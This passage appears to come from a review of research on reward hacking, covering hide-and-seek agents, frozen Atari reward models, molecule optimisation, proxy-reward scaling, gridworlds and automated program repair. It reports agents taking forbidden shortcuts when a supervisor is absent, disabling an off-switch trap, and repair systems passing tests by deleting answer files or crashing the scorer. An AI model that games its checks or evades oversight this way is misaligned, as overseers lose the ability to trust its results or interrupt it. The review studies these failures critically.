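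To keep the hiders close to the food, the researchers penalized them for going near the outer wall. They tried three versions of this penalty.

| Penalty near the wall | Training needed | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | The hiders got out before the trap closed |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | The hiders kept to the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

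Each tightening of the rule doubled the training needed to find the trick and made the trick slightly more elaborate. A researcher who stopped at 50 billion samples would have seen it only in the version without a penalty, and might have concluded that the penalty prevented it. By 150 billion, it would have appeared in all three versions. The penalty wasn't meant to prevent the trick, and the number of runs is unknown, but the result illustrates how a stronger search can get around a rule that was enough to stop a weaker one.

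More search didn't always produce the intended behaviour. In another variant, food reappeared at random places in a central square, and the researchers wanted the hiders to build a fort around the whole square. The hiders learned to do this after 15 billion samples when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and settled on a small fort that protected only themselves.

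### Frozen reward models

In hide-and-seek, each team changes the problem the other faces. A learned reward that stays fixed during training avoids this. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips and marked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned from up to 6,800 comparisons to predict how much reward each moment deserved. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. The reward model was the proxy, and the hidden game score was the true reward.

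Ibarz and colleagues normally let the reward model keep learning from new clips while the agent trained. They then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it for 50 million steps (200 million frames). In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply. The agents had found behaviour that the model overvalued, and they performed far worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning.

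Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in the other six games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The frozen model was fully trained from the start, which should have made the task easier, but in all nine games its results were not significantly better than those of a model that kept learning.

The three collapses match the expectation of Krakovna and colleagues more closely than anything in the Atari comparisons between algorithms. The game, the observations and the proxy stayed fixed, and the researchers recorded both the proxy and true rewards. Within a single run, the agent did better by the true reward after less training than after more. However, Ibarz and colleagues plot only one run for each of these games and don't state the training time at which the score began to fall. They varied only training time, so the results don't show whether a larger network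 or a better algorithm would have reached the exploits sooner.

The three games are the hardest of the nine to explore, and Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye give points so rarely that in many pairs of clips neither clip earns any. The reward model learns little from such pairs. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the reward models matched the game score less well over short stretches than over long ones, which an agent can exploit when the timing of rewards matters. For instance, a model might reward approaching a key as well as taking it, and an agent could then earn a great deal by approaching the key repeatedly.

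An agent can exploit its reward without its score ever collapsing. In Seaquest, agents trained with a reward model that kept learning never learned to bring the submarine up for air. They couldn't see when a game ended and received only a small penalty when it did, which the extra time for shooting more than made up for. These agents scored about 500, while the same learning algorithm trained directly on the game score reached 12,400. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents trained on the game score got their reward at every step, but it suggests that the low score had more to do with the reward than with the agents' ability. Because the score was never high, it also had little room to fall.

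Freezing the reward model stopped the annotator from correcting it, but did not make the search any stronger. In ordinary training, once an exploit appeared often enough in the clips, the annotator marked it as worse and the model learned to give it less reward. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the score drop as the predicted reward rose, especially when they added errors to the comparisons, but the score later recovered. Exploits therefore appeared whether or not the reward model was frozen, and lasted only when the annotator could not correct it. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that a human who keeps revising a proxy can get steady improvement.

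When people were the annotators, some problems came from what they rewarded. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past and taking an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, though the game doesn't deduct points for them, and the agent became passive.

### The dispute over molecule design

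Chemists also use learned scores to search for potential drugs. A program proposes molecules, a model predicts how likely each one is to act on a given protein, and the program adjusts its proposals to raise the prediction. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) asked whether such programs find molecules that work or only molecules that score well on one particular model.

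They split each of three sets of tested molecules in half and trained three models on each set. The first model, trained on one half, supplied the score to optimize. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. These two served as controls and were not used in the optimization. All three models were random forests (collections of decision trees), and the score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. If a molecule really has the features that make it active, all three models should rate it highly.

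Renz and colleagues tried three optimizers: a genetic algorithm that edits molecular structures, a neural network that repeatedly retrains on its own best proposals, and a swarm of search points that share information. As optimization went on, the gap widened between the optimized score and both control scores, which stayed lower on average and sometimes declined. They concluded that the optimizers were exploiting quirks of the model and of its training data. They recommended stopping optimization when the control scores stop rising. This rule is simpler than Karwowski and colleagues' but uses some of the data for the controls.

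Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but rejected this interpretation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training the models, and added close chemical variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates. No optimizer was involved, yet among the molecules that the first model rated highest, its score differed from that of the model trained on the other half by about 0.3 on average. For one protein, EGFR, the best molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first model and below 0.2 on the other. An optimizer that just found more such molecules would produce a gap without exploiting anything new.

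Such disagreement is likely because the datasets contain between 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 are active. The EGFR dataset has 40 active molecules, so each half contains about 20. The trees could also make a separate rule for a single training molecule, so a high score might mean little more than that a molecule resembles one of those 20.

Selecting on any imperfect score can widen the gap while the true value keeps rising, so a growing gap is weak evidence of gaming. A falling control score is stronger evidence, but only if it falls below what ordinary molecules with the same optimized score would get.

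Langevin and colleagues made that comparison by estimating, for each stage of each run, the range in which 95 percent of control scores would lie if the generated molecules behaved like ordinary ones. The average control score never fell below that range. This is a lenient test, because it compares a group's average with the spread of individual molecules. If individual control scores normally ranged from 0.05 to 0.6 with an average of 0.3, a group averaging 0.1 would pass, although something would clearly be wrong with it. Comparing averages with averages would have been stricter. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizers may still exploit quirks of the models.

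They then built two tasks on which the models' predictions agreed from the start. One used a different protein, with similar molecules put into opposite halves of the data. The other kept one of the original datasets, JAK2, but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required each final branch of a tree to cover at least three molecules. With the same three optimizers, the gap nearly disappeared. This is better evidence for their account, because the gap stayed small even though the search was no weaker than before. But they also started the optimizers from the molecules they had set aside, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database. The new starting point may have kept the search close to molecules that the models could predict accurately, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the better models.

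Neither group had a true reward, which would require making the molecules and testing them in a laboratory. The control models learn from the same kind of data as the model they check, so all three can be wrong about a molecule in the same way. In the two improved tasks, where the scores agreed, the neural network still proposed molecules that a chemist would reject, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing bonds between sulphur atoms. These molecules are more convincing evidence of gaming than the gap between the scores, but Langevin and colleagues show samples only from the end of each run, so readers cannot tell whether the molecules got worse during optimization.

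## Experiments that vary the agent's capability

Pan and colleagues compared agents of different capability to test whether more capable ones game their rewards more. They built tasks with nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents of many sizes on each one, and measured the true reward. Few studies of classical agents test this so directly. The molecule designers and Ibarz and colleagues, for example, let an optimizer run for longer against a fixed score.

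Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They say it depends on model size, the number of training steps, the available actions and the quality of the observations. They varied model size for all nine proxies and tested each of the other three factors in a single environment.

### Nine flawed rewards

The nine proxies come from four environments. One is a traffic simulator in which most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. It observes the position and speed of its cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. One road network has an on-ramp where cars merge onto a highway, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

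In the COVID environment, the agent sets social distancing rules for a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. Every day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can tighten, relax or keep the rules. In the glucose environment, it doses a simulated diabetic patient with insulin every five minutes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores points for destroying enemies.

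Some of the proxies include everything that matters but give part of it the wrong weight. Others use a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. One proxy measures speed on only part of the road. The table lists all nine proxies and how larger models affected the true reward.

| Environment | Algorithm | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
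|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | PPO | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | PPO | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | PPO | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | PPO | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | PPO | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
| COVID | PPO | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
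| Riverraid | IMPALA | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | IMPALA | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | SAC | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues trained agents in each environment with only one widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, IMPALA or SAC), so the results can't show whether a better algorithm games the reward more. They changed the width and depth of the policy network and of a second network that estimates future reward. The number of parameters varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.

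True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it dropped sharply once the model passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition.

### The car that never merges

In the on-ramp task, one proxy replaces average commute time with average speed, which sounds almost interchangeable with it. Agents with small networks let the autonomous car merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp, so the highway cars no longer have to make room for it and average speed rises. But the people in the stopped car never arrive, and the average commute gets longer. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic agents later blocked on-ramps in much the same way.

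An invented example shows how both averages can rise. Twenty cars are driving along a kilometre of highway, and one car on the ramp has the same distance to go. The simulation stops after five minutes.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 21.9 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average commute | 46 seconds | 52 seconds |

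The stopped car can lower the average speed only so much, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its commute time grows for as long as it waits. If the simulation ran for ten minutes, the average commute would be 67 seconds, while the average speed would still be 23.8 metres per second.

Pan and colleagues don't explain why small networks didn't learn to stand still, which is about the simplest thing a car can do. If the same policy also controls autonomous cars already on the highway, constant braking would hold up the traffic behind them. The network would then have to treat cars on the ramp differently, which may take more capacity. But small networks may also have been able to represent the exploit and just not learned it. Either way, the exploit isn't subtle, because anyone watching the simulation would notice a car that never leaves the ramp.

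### Do more capable agents game more?

Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves, and three of the five harmful ones are about traffic, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often capability makes gaming worse. The harm appeared in three of the four environments, and the sudden drops in only two.

Two of the harmful cases also depend on what counts as the true reward. When the COVID proxy ignored political cost, larger models imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger models did better for health and the economy. Pan and colleagues count the outcome as harmful because strict rules without visible signs of infection may cause unrest. That fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an optimizer sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out, but some governments might accept the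 trade.

In the glucose environment, the proxy is the medical risk from dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Larger models reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At these prices, the larger models' treatment was more expensive overall, though a patient with good insurance would still prefer it.

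For four proxies, larger models did no harm. The clearest case is the Riverraid proxy that rewards the plane for staying alive and penalizes it for shooting. Pan and colleagues call this a "pacifist run" and use the ordinary game score as the true reward. Although the game is about destroying enemies, passing checkpoints also earns points. Larger models steered better, survived much longer and earned points this way, so both rewards rose.

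Even so, some agents on this task exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. The agent then collects reward for surviving without firing. Its game score should be very low, because a stationary plane passes no checkpoints. Pan and colleagues don't report how many agents used the bug or how large those agents were. If those agents were mostly small, greater capability reduced gaming on this task, but if they were among the largest, the favourable trend hides some serious failures.

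The correlation between proxy and true reward only partly predicted whether true reward would fall. Pan and colleagues calculated it for each model from 30 episodes, both in the first 1 percent of training and when the proxy reward peaked. True reward did not fall for pairs with a very high correlation, but it fell for several pairs with a clearly positive one. Only the proxy that used average speed on the merging road had a negative correlation. A designer who checked whether the two rewards usually rose and fell together would therefore have found nothing alarming for most of the harmful proxies.

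### Longer training in Riverraid

The test of training time also used Riverraid. The true reward was for staying alive as many frames as possible while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalized jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first. With further training, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell, as Krakovna and colleagues would expect.

This seems to conflict with the summary of the nine proxies, which lists as harmless a Riverraid proxy that puts too little weight on smooth movement. The two proxies are probably the same, because the summary contains only one of this kind for the game. But the summary describes the true objective as scoring points with smooth movement, while the training-time test refers to staying alive. Pan and colleagues don't reconcile the two descriptions.

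If the true reward was the same in both, the summary may cover only the effect of model size. Longer training would then have reduced true reward on a task where larger networks did not, so the answer would depend on whether search strength was measured by training time or model size. If the true rewards differed, the training-time result comes from a tenth combination that the summary omits, and nobody knows how model size would affect it.

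### Finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely an agent could act. In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. An acceleration of 0.3 rounds to 0 with a step of 1 but stays 0.3 with a step of 0.1. At a fixed model size, smaller steps left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.

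Better observation had a similar but weaker effect. In the COVID environment, Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent more accurate information about infections. As testing increased, the proxy reward, which again ignored political cost, showed no clear trend, and the true reward fell slightly.

The proxy reward hardly changed here, so the fall in true reward is not obviously a case of the usual problem, in which an agent raises the proxy at the expense of something else. Many policies may earn almost the same proxy reward but very different true rewards, and changing the actions or information available to the agent may affect which policy it learns. For example, an agent with better tests can tighten the rules before hospitals begin to fill. It may do about as well on infections and restrictions overall, but it imposes the rules when the public sees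 no reason for them.

Neither change isolates search strength, because more testing gives the agent new information and finer steps let it use accelerations that were previously unavailable. An exploit that appears only with better tests may have been impossible without them, rather than just hard to find. One could check by training agents that have poor tests for far longer or with far larger networks. If they still never imposed the early restrictions, better information would be the likely reason that agents with better tests do.

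Only model size and training time, then, vary search strength while leaving the environment, actions and observations alone.

### Sudden drops and the number of runs

Pan and colleagues don't state how many agents of each size they trained on a proxy, and they report no error bars. They give episode counts for some evaluations, such as 30 for each correlation. Repeated episodes only show how much a finished policy's results vary between episodes, so we can't tell from them whether another agent of the same size, trained from a different random start, would have learned the same behaviour.

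This uncertainty matters most for the phase transitions. A car either merges or stays on the ramp, so any one agent's true reward is likely to be either high or low. Suppose the chance of learning to stop the car rises steadily from 10 percent for the smallest network to 90 percent for the largest. If the researchers trained one agent per size, a plot of true reward would show one or more abrupt jumps at positions that depend on luck, whereas the average over twenty agents per size would decline gradually.

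Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from smaller models gives little notice of a phase transition. That would be right if agents began stopping the car only above a certain model size. If the probability of this behavior rose gradually with size, someone who trained several small agents would already see it in a few of them.

The agents may have differed in something other than size. Pan and colleagues took most training settings from earlier projects, but not the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, and they don't say whether it was the same for every size. Chance is a less likely explanation. If size made no difference and each agent had a 50 percent chance of stopping the car, the chance that eight agents would split cleanly by size, with the smaller ones merging and the larger ones stopping, would be less than 3 percent.

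They also didn't train agents directly on the true reward. Where the proxy reward rose as the true reward fell, incompetence probably doesn't explain the fall, because the larger agents were better at what they were trained to do. Incompetence is harder to rule out in the experiments on actions and observations. For instance, finer control may make driving harder to learn, in which case an agent trained on the true reward might also have done worse.

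Pan and colleagues measured how easily a computer could detect the gaming. They assembled 74 policies from the traffic and COVID environments, leaving out ambiguous cases. One of the researchers compared the policies' true rewards and labelled 38 problematic and 36 acceptable. Three automatic detectors then compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted model of small to medium size. For the agents that stopped the merging car, the detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 53 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

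An exploit can therefore be obvious on video and still be hard for a program to detect from the agent's actions. Pan and colleagues don't break the results down by model size, so it is unknown whether larger agents' exploits were harder to detect.

On the merging road, the author labeled 7 of 10 policies trained on a misweighted proxy "problematic". Yet this seems to be one of the harmless cases, the proxy with too small a penalty for acceleration, which according to the summary caused no fall in true reward. Both findings may be right, because the author judged policies relative to one another, and the low scorers need not have been the largest models.

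### Two algorithms in the same small worlds

Another way to vary search strength is to change the algorithm, though algorithms differ in kind as well as in strength. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two algorithms on a set of grid worlds of at most ten by ten cells. One was Rainbow, the improved version of DQN that Toromanoff and colleagues later tested on Atari. The other was A2C, which adjusts a policy directly according to how well its recent actions turned out. Each world has a visible reward, the proxy, and a hidden performance score, the true reward.

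Both algorithms gamed the reward in four worlds:

- In a boat race modelled on CoastRunners, they moved back and forth over a single arrow tile instead of completing laps.
- In a garden, where the reward counts tomatoes that look watered, they used a bucket that made every tomato look watered.
- In a warehouse puzzle, they pushed a box into a position from which they could not move it back.
- In a world with a supervisor who is present half the time, they took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

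The boat race shows why the choice of algorithm mattered so little. The agent gains 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point for every step. Moving back and forth therefore earns 1 point every two steps, or 50 points in an episode of 100 steps. Driving round the track earns the same, but the agent has to learn a whole lap. As with Feldt's aircraft brakes, the exploit is easier to find and scores at least as well, so weak and strong search should both settle on it.

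The algorithms differed in a fifth world, where a cell in a corridor has a 50 percent chance of trapping the agent for the rest of the episode, which represents an operator switching the agent off. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the trap, but the designers want it to ignore the button. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow did not.

Rainbow behaved better because of how it learns. It estimates the value of the best actions available even when it has just done something else, so interruptions don't count against the direct route. A2C estimates the value of its own behaviour, interruptions included. Leike and colleagues point out that theory predicted this difference. Rainbow's better behaviour also depended on a small change to its code, which made it learn from the action actually taken instead of the one it had proposed.

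Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps from 20 random starts, then discarded the worst-performing 25 percent of runs because A2C was unstable. If they judged performance by the visible reward, they may have removed runs that never found the exploit, and the remaining 15 would exaggerate how reliably the algorithms gamed their rewards. The agents also needed a lot of tuning before they maximized the visible reward at all. The untuned agents would have been a useful weaker comparison, but Leike and colleagues don't report their hidden scores.

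### Rewards designed around one algorithm

Designers usually choose a reward by trying several versions on the algorithm they already have. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts by Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023), 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues then asked whether such a reward still works when the algorithm changes.

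Booth and colleagues tested agents in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried nine values for each number and excluded combinations that obviously encouraged the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions.

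A reward that seems plausible can still favor the wrong behavior. For example, a designer might give the agent 1 point for each step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, half a point when it is hungry but not thirsty, and nothing otherwise. An agent that stays by the water and drinks continually earns about 90 points in an episode without eating. If the food is far away, this may earn more than making the trip to eat. An agent that hasn't yet learned to stay near the water may therefore look better to the designer than one that has.

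Booth and colleagues tested reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, under different settings, and with A2C, PPO and an improved version of DQN. Some reward functions worked well with one algorithm or setting and poorly with another. Rankings of the reward functions by the resulting agents' true performance were largely uncorrelated between set-ups.

One of these settings was the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away retains 90 percent of its value with a factor of 0.99, but only 0.1 percent with a factor of 0.5. The experiment supports the view of Sorg and colleagues that the best reward depends on the agent's limits. For example, points for drinking may help a short-sighted agent but distract one that can plan the whole trip.

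The results suggest a reason why a new algorithm might appear to game its reward function more, even if it is no stronger than the old one. If a designer picks the best of 5,196 reward functions for one algorithm, and a function's rank with that algorithm barely predicts its rank with another, the chosen function will on average be mediocre with the other algorithm, and performance would drop after the switch. The results don't show that stronger algorithms do worse, since a reward function's performance could change in either direction.

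People also make mistakes that no choice of algorithm can fix. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this world. In 68 percent of cases, the reward was too closely fitted to the chosen algorithm or settings. In 53 percent, maximizing the reward would have led to behaviour quite different from what the expert intended. The experts tended to judge each action on its own, while the algorithms add up reward over the whole episode. A small reward for drinking seems reasonable for a single step but can dominate the total after 200 steps.

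### Comparing five algorithms by automatic detection

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) attempted a broader comparison in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They trained PPO, SAC, DQN, Rainbow and A3C (a parallel relative of A2C) in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 recorded episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them. The rate was highest for A3C (26.4 percent) and lowest for SAC (17.8 percent).

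Shihab and colleagues attribute the difference to A3C's aggressive exploration and SAC's cautious updates, but they didn't vary exploration within a single algorithm. The difference is also weak evidence that stronger search leads to more gaming, because A3C is the older algorithm and not clearly the better optimizer, and they don't report whether it earned more proxy reward.

Six automatic detectors classified the other 13,091 episodes, and an episode counted as hacking if at least three flagged it. Several of the detectors measure how unusual an episode is. One flags scores far outside the normal range, which an agent could also reach by becoming exceptionally good at the task. Another flags unusual sequences of actions, which an algorithm that explores more will produce more often. A third sets its threshold so that about 10 percent of its training episodes exceed it. The detectors may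 therefore report more hacking for A3C only because it behaves more erratically.

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that using detectors to label the data is circular, and they treat the results on the larger set as exploratory. The experts' labels are better evidence. Judged against those labels, 78 percent of the detectors' alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 82 percent of the hacking. But errors may be more common for some algorithms than for others, and Shihab and colleagues don't report them by algorithm.

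The timing figures are harder to accept. Shihab and colleagues report that hacking typically emerged between episodes 200 and 800. But if they tried every combination of the fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random starts, they would have made 750 runs, with only about 20 episodes per run. They may have recorded only a sample of episodes or skipped many combinations, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Their finding that hacking began suddenly in 24 percent of cases and gradually in 67 percent is therefore weak evidence about phase transitions.

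They also ran 600 controlled training runs that varied the reward but not the search. Hacking was 31 percentage points lower when the reward was well aligned with the true objective, and 19 points lower when the agent received reward frequently rather than rarely. Both effects are much larger than the 9-point gap between A3C and SAC, but they depend on the same detection method.

### Longer horizons and language models

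*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of planning further ahead, both in a grid world and with language models. Agents that optimized over a longer horizon could learn multi-step exploits that short-sighted training discouraged. This links planning ahead to gaming more directly than the tiny average effect in Karwowski and colleagues' random worlds does. But the proposed remedy combines a short horizon with an overseer's approval of each step, so it changes the reward as well as the search.

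Researchers have varied search strength more directly in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when such models optimize a learned reward too far. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of Leike and colleagues' worlds. Models of every size learned the back-and-forth trick in the boat race. In the supervisor world, the largest model earned more hidden reward than the smaller ones, but its hidden score was still about 15 points below its visible score, the average loss for an agent that takes the shortcut in every unsupervised episode. Çağatan and Zhao stopped training the largest model on both tasks before it had fully converged. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs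 of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and exploit rates rose by 32 to 170 percent. Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect that varied between tasks.

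## Program repair and software testing, where exploits can be counted

Software engineers use evolutionary and learning search to repair or find bugs in ordinary programs. The program stays the same during the search, and afterwards people can count the flaws that the search exploited or exposed. These counts help show whether more search turns up more exploits, though repair and testing differ in how closely they resemble gaming.

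Program repair is a closer match than software testing to the CoastRunners case, in which a boat circled a lagoon only because circling earned points. A repair system is scored on whether a program passes its tests, and it exploits a weak test only because that is one way to pass. A testing tool is scored on finding flaws, so it searches for them whether or not they help with any other task.

### How GenProg passed its tests

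GenProg repairs C programs by evolution. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. GenProg makes many altered copies of the program, for instance by deleting statements or inserting statements from elsewhere in the code. It runs each copy on the tests and uses the copies that pass the most to produce the next generation. The number of passed tests is the proxy reward. The true reward is whether the repaired program does what its developers want, including on inputs that no test covers.

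Two of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected concern GenProg. In one, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that its output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the other, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that candidate and all the others because it had nothing to compare.

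### How many repairs were correct

The anecdotes don't show how often this happens. GenProg's developers reported that their 414 published patches fixed 55 of 105 bugs in eight large open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests and examined the patches that passed. Only 110 of the 414 passed every test, and only 5 were correct, fixing 2 of the 105 bugs.

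Most of the other 304 patches got through because of faults in the software that ran the tests. The test script for PHP was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the interpreter it was trying to repair. A patch that crashed the interpreter could therefore crash the test script, and the scoring code counted the crash as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches actually passed the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, so 137 of the 155 libtiff patches got through without producing the right output. Since GenProg was optimizing these faulty scores, 409 of its 414 high-scoring patches did not do what the designer intended.

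Of the 110 patches that passed the real tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Deletion works when a test triggers a bug in a feature that no other test uses, because removing the feature also removes the failure. For one libtiff bug, the patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run their own code. These exploits are crude, but they don't show in the score, and a developer has to understand the code to notice what is missing.

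Finding these exploits takes very little search. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, by forcing a condition to be always true or always false, making a function return early, or deleting a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order and accepts the first that passes the tests. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two other repair systems.

| System | How it searches | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a patch that passes every test | Bugs correctly repaired |
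|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolution | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random changes | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | Checks whether patches are equivalent | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | Deletions in a fixed order | 105 | 27 | 3 |

RSRepair's rate can't be compared with the others because its developers tried it only on bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed. Kali passed the tests without correctly fixing the bug in 24 cases, compared with 16 for GenProg. For the bugs it patched, Kali had only about 700 to 1,700 candidate changes to choose from.

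Evolution gave GenProg little advantage because most of the faulty programs failed only one test. If a program already passes 49 of 50 tests, no partial repair can score higher than the original, so selection can't guide the search, which becomes nearly random. The table therefore compares several kinds of weak search and can't show what a much stronger one would do. But it does show that the exploit is often easier to find than the intended solution and scores just as well, as with Feldt's aircraft brakes.

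Qi and colleagues also tried closing the loopholes. They corrected the scoring software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg wherever it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. New exploits also followed the rule change in Krčah's work with jumping creatures, but GenProg's ran out after one more round.

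No correct patches replaced them. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space rarely contained one. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's space.

### Larger search spaces

If none of the changes a system can try is a correct repair, the obvious remedy is to let it try more kinds of change. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, tested this on SPR and a related system, Prophet. Each system lists candidate changes, tries them in order of priority and proposes the first patch that passes every test. SPR orders the candidates by rules that its designers wrote, while Prophet uses a model trained on human developers' patches to estimate how likely each candidate is to be correct.

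Long and Rinard enlarged the search space by letting the systems alter more statements in the program (from 100 up to 2,000), use more complicated conditions, and use more complicated replacement expressions. Combining these options gave 16 search spaces, and every run had a limit of 12 hours. Of the original 105 bugs, 36 were actually deliberate changes to the software, so they used the other 69. For 24 of the 69, at least one of the spaces contained a correct patch.

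The table totals Prophet's results on those 24 bugs for five of the spaces. The columns for correct, wrong and missing patches count only bugs for which the space contained a correct patch. The last two columns cover all the patches Prophet found in 12 hours, including those after the first.

| Search space | Correct patch available | Correct patch came first | Wrong patch came first | No patch in 12 hours | Patches that passed all tests | Of these, correct |
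|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2,760 | 20 |
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 2,849 | 25 |
| 200, with more conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 11,415 | 19 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 1,346 | 17 |
| 2,000, with both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 8,102 | 11 |

The largest search space contained correct patches for five more bugs than the standard one. Yet Prophet correctly repaired only 6 bugs in it, down from 15, and the number of bugs for which a wrong patch came first rose from 4 to 11. Even in the standard space, fewer than 1% of the patches that passed the tests were correct.

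This looks like the outcome Krakovna and colleagues expected, but it doesn't test search strength, because the larger spaces offered more possible changes and Prophet had no more time to search them. The closest parallel is Pan and colleagues' experiment that gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration.

Long and Rinard didn't vary the running time, but we can use their counts to bound the effect of a longer run. A wrong patch that comes first stays first however long the run continues. In the largest space, Prophet ran out of time on seven bugs before finding a patch. If it had kept searching until it found a patch for each, and all seven had been correct, it would have repaired 13 bugs, still fewer than the 15 it repaired in the standard space. If all seven had been wrong, the number of bugs with a wrong patch in first place would have risen from 11 to 18.

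Reading more of the patches helps a little. A developer who checked up to ten of Prophet's patches for each bug would have found a correct one for 16 bugs in the standard search space and 8 in the largest.

The comparison between SPR and Prophet is cleaner, because both searched the same spaces with the same tests and time limit. In the standard space, SPR's first patch was correct for 11 bugs and wrong for 7, while Prophet's was correct for 15 and wrong for 4. The better method produced fewer exploits because its model contains information about good patches that the tests leave out, which is different from being better at maximizing the test score. Prophet's advantage disappeared in the largest space, where SPR repaired 7 bugs and Prophet repaired 6.

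Better tests seem to matter more than the method. PHP has 8,471 tests, while none of the other programs has more than 773. In the standard search space, Prophet found about 22 passing patches per bug in PHP and about 233 per bug in the others. For three of the PHP bugs, only correct patches passed. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the tests, which is plausible, though the programs differ in other ways too. Even for PHP, Prophet produced 10 correct repairs in the standard space but 4 in the largest.

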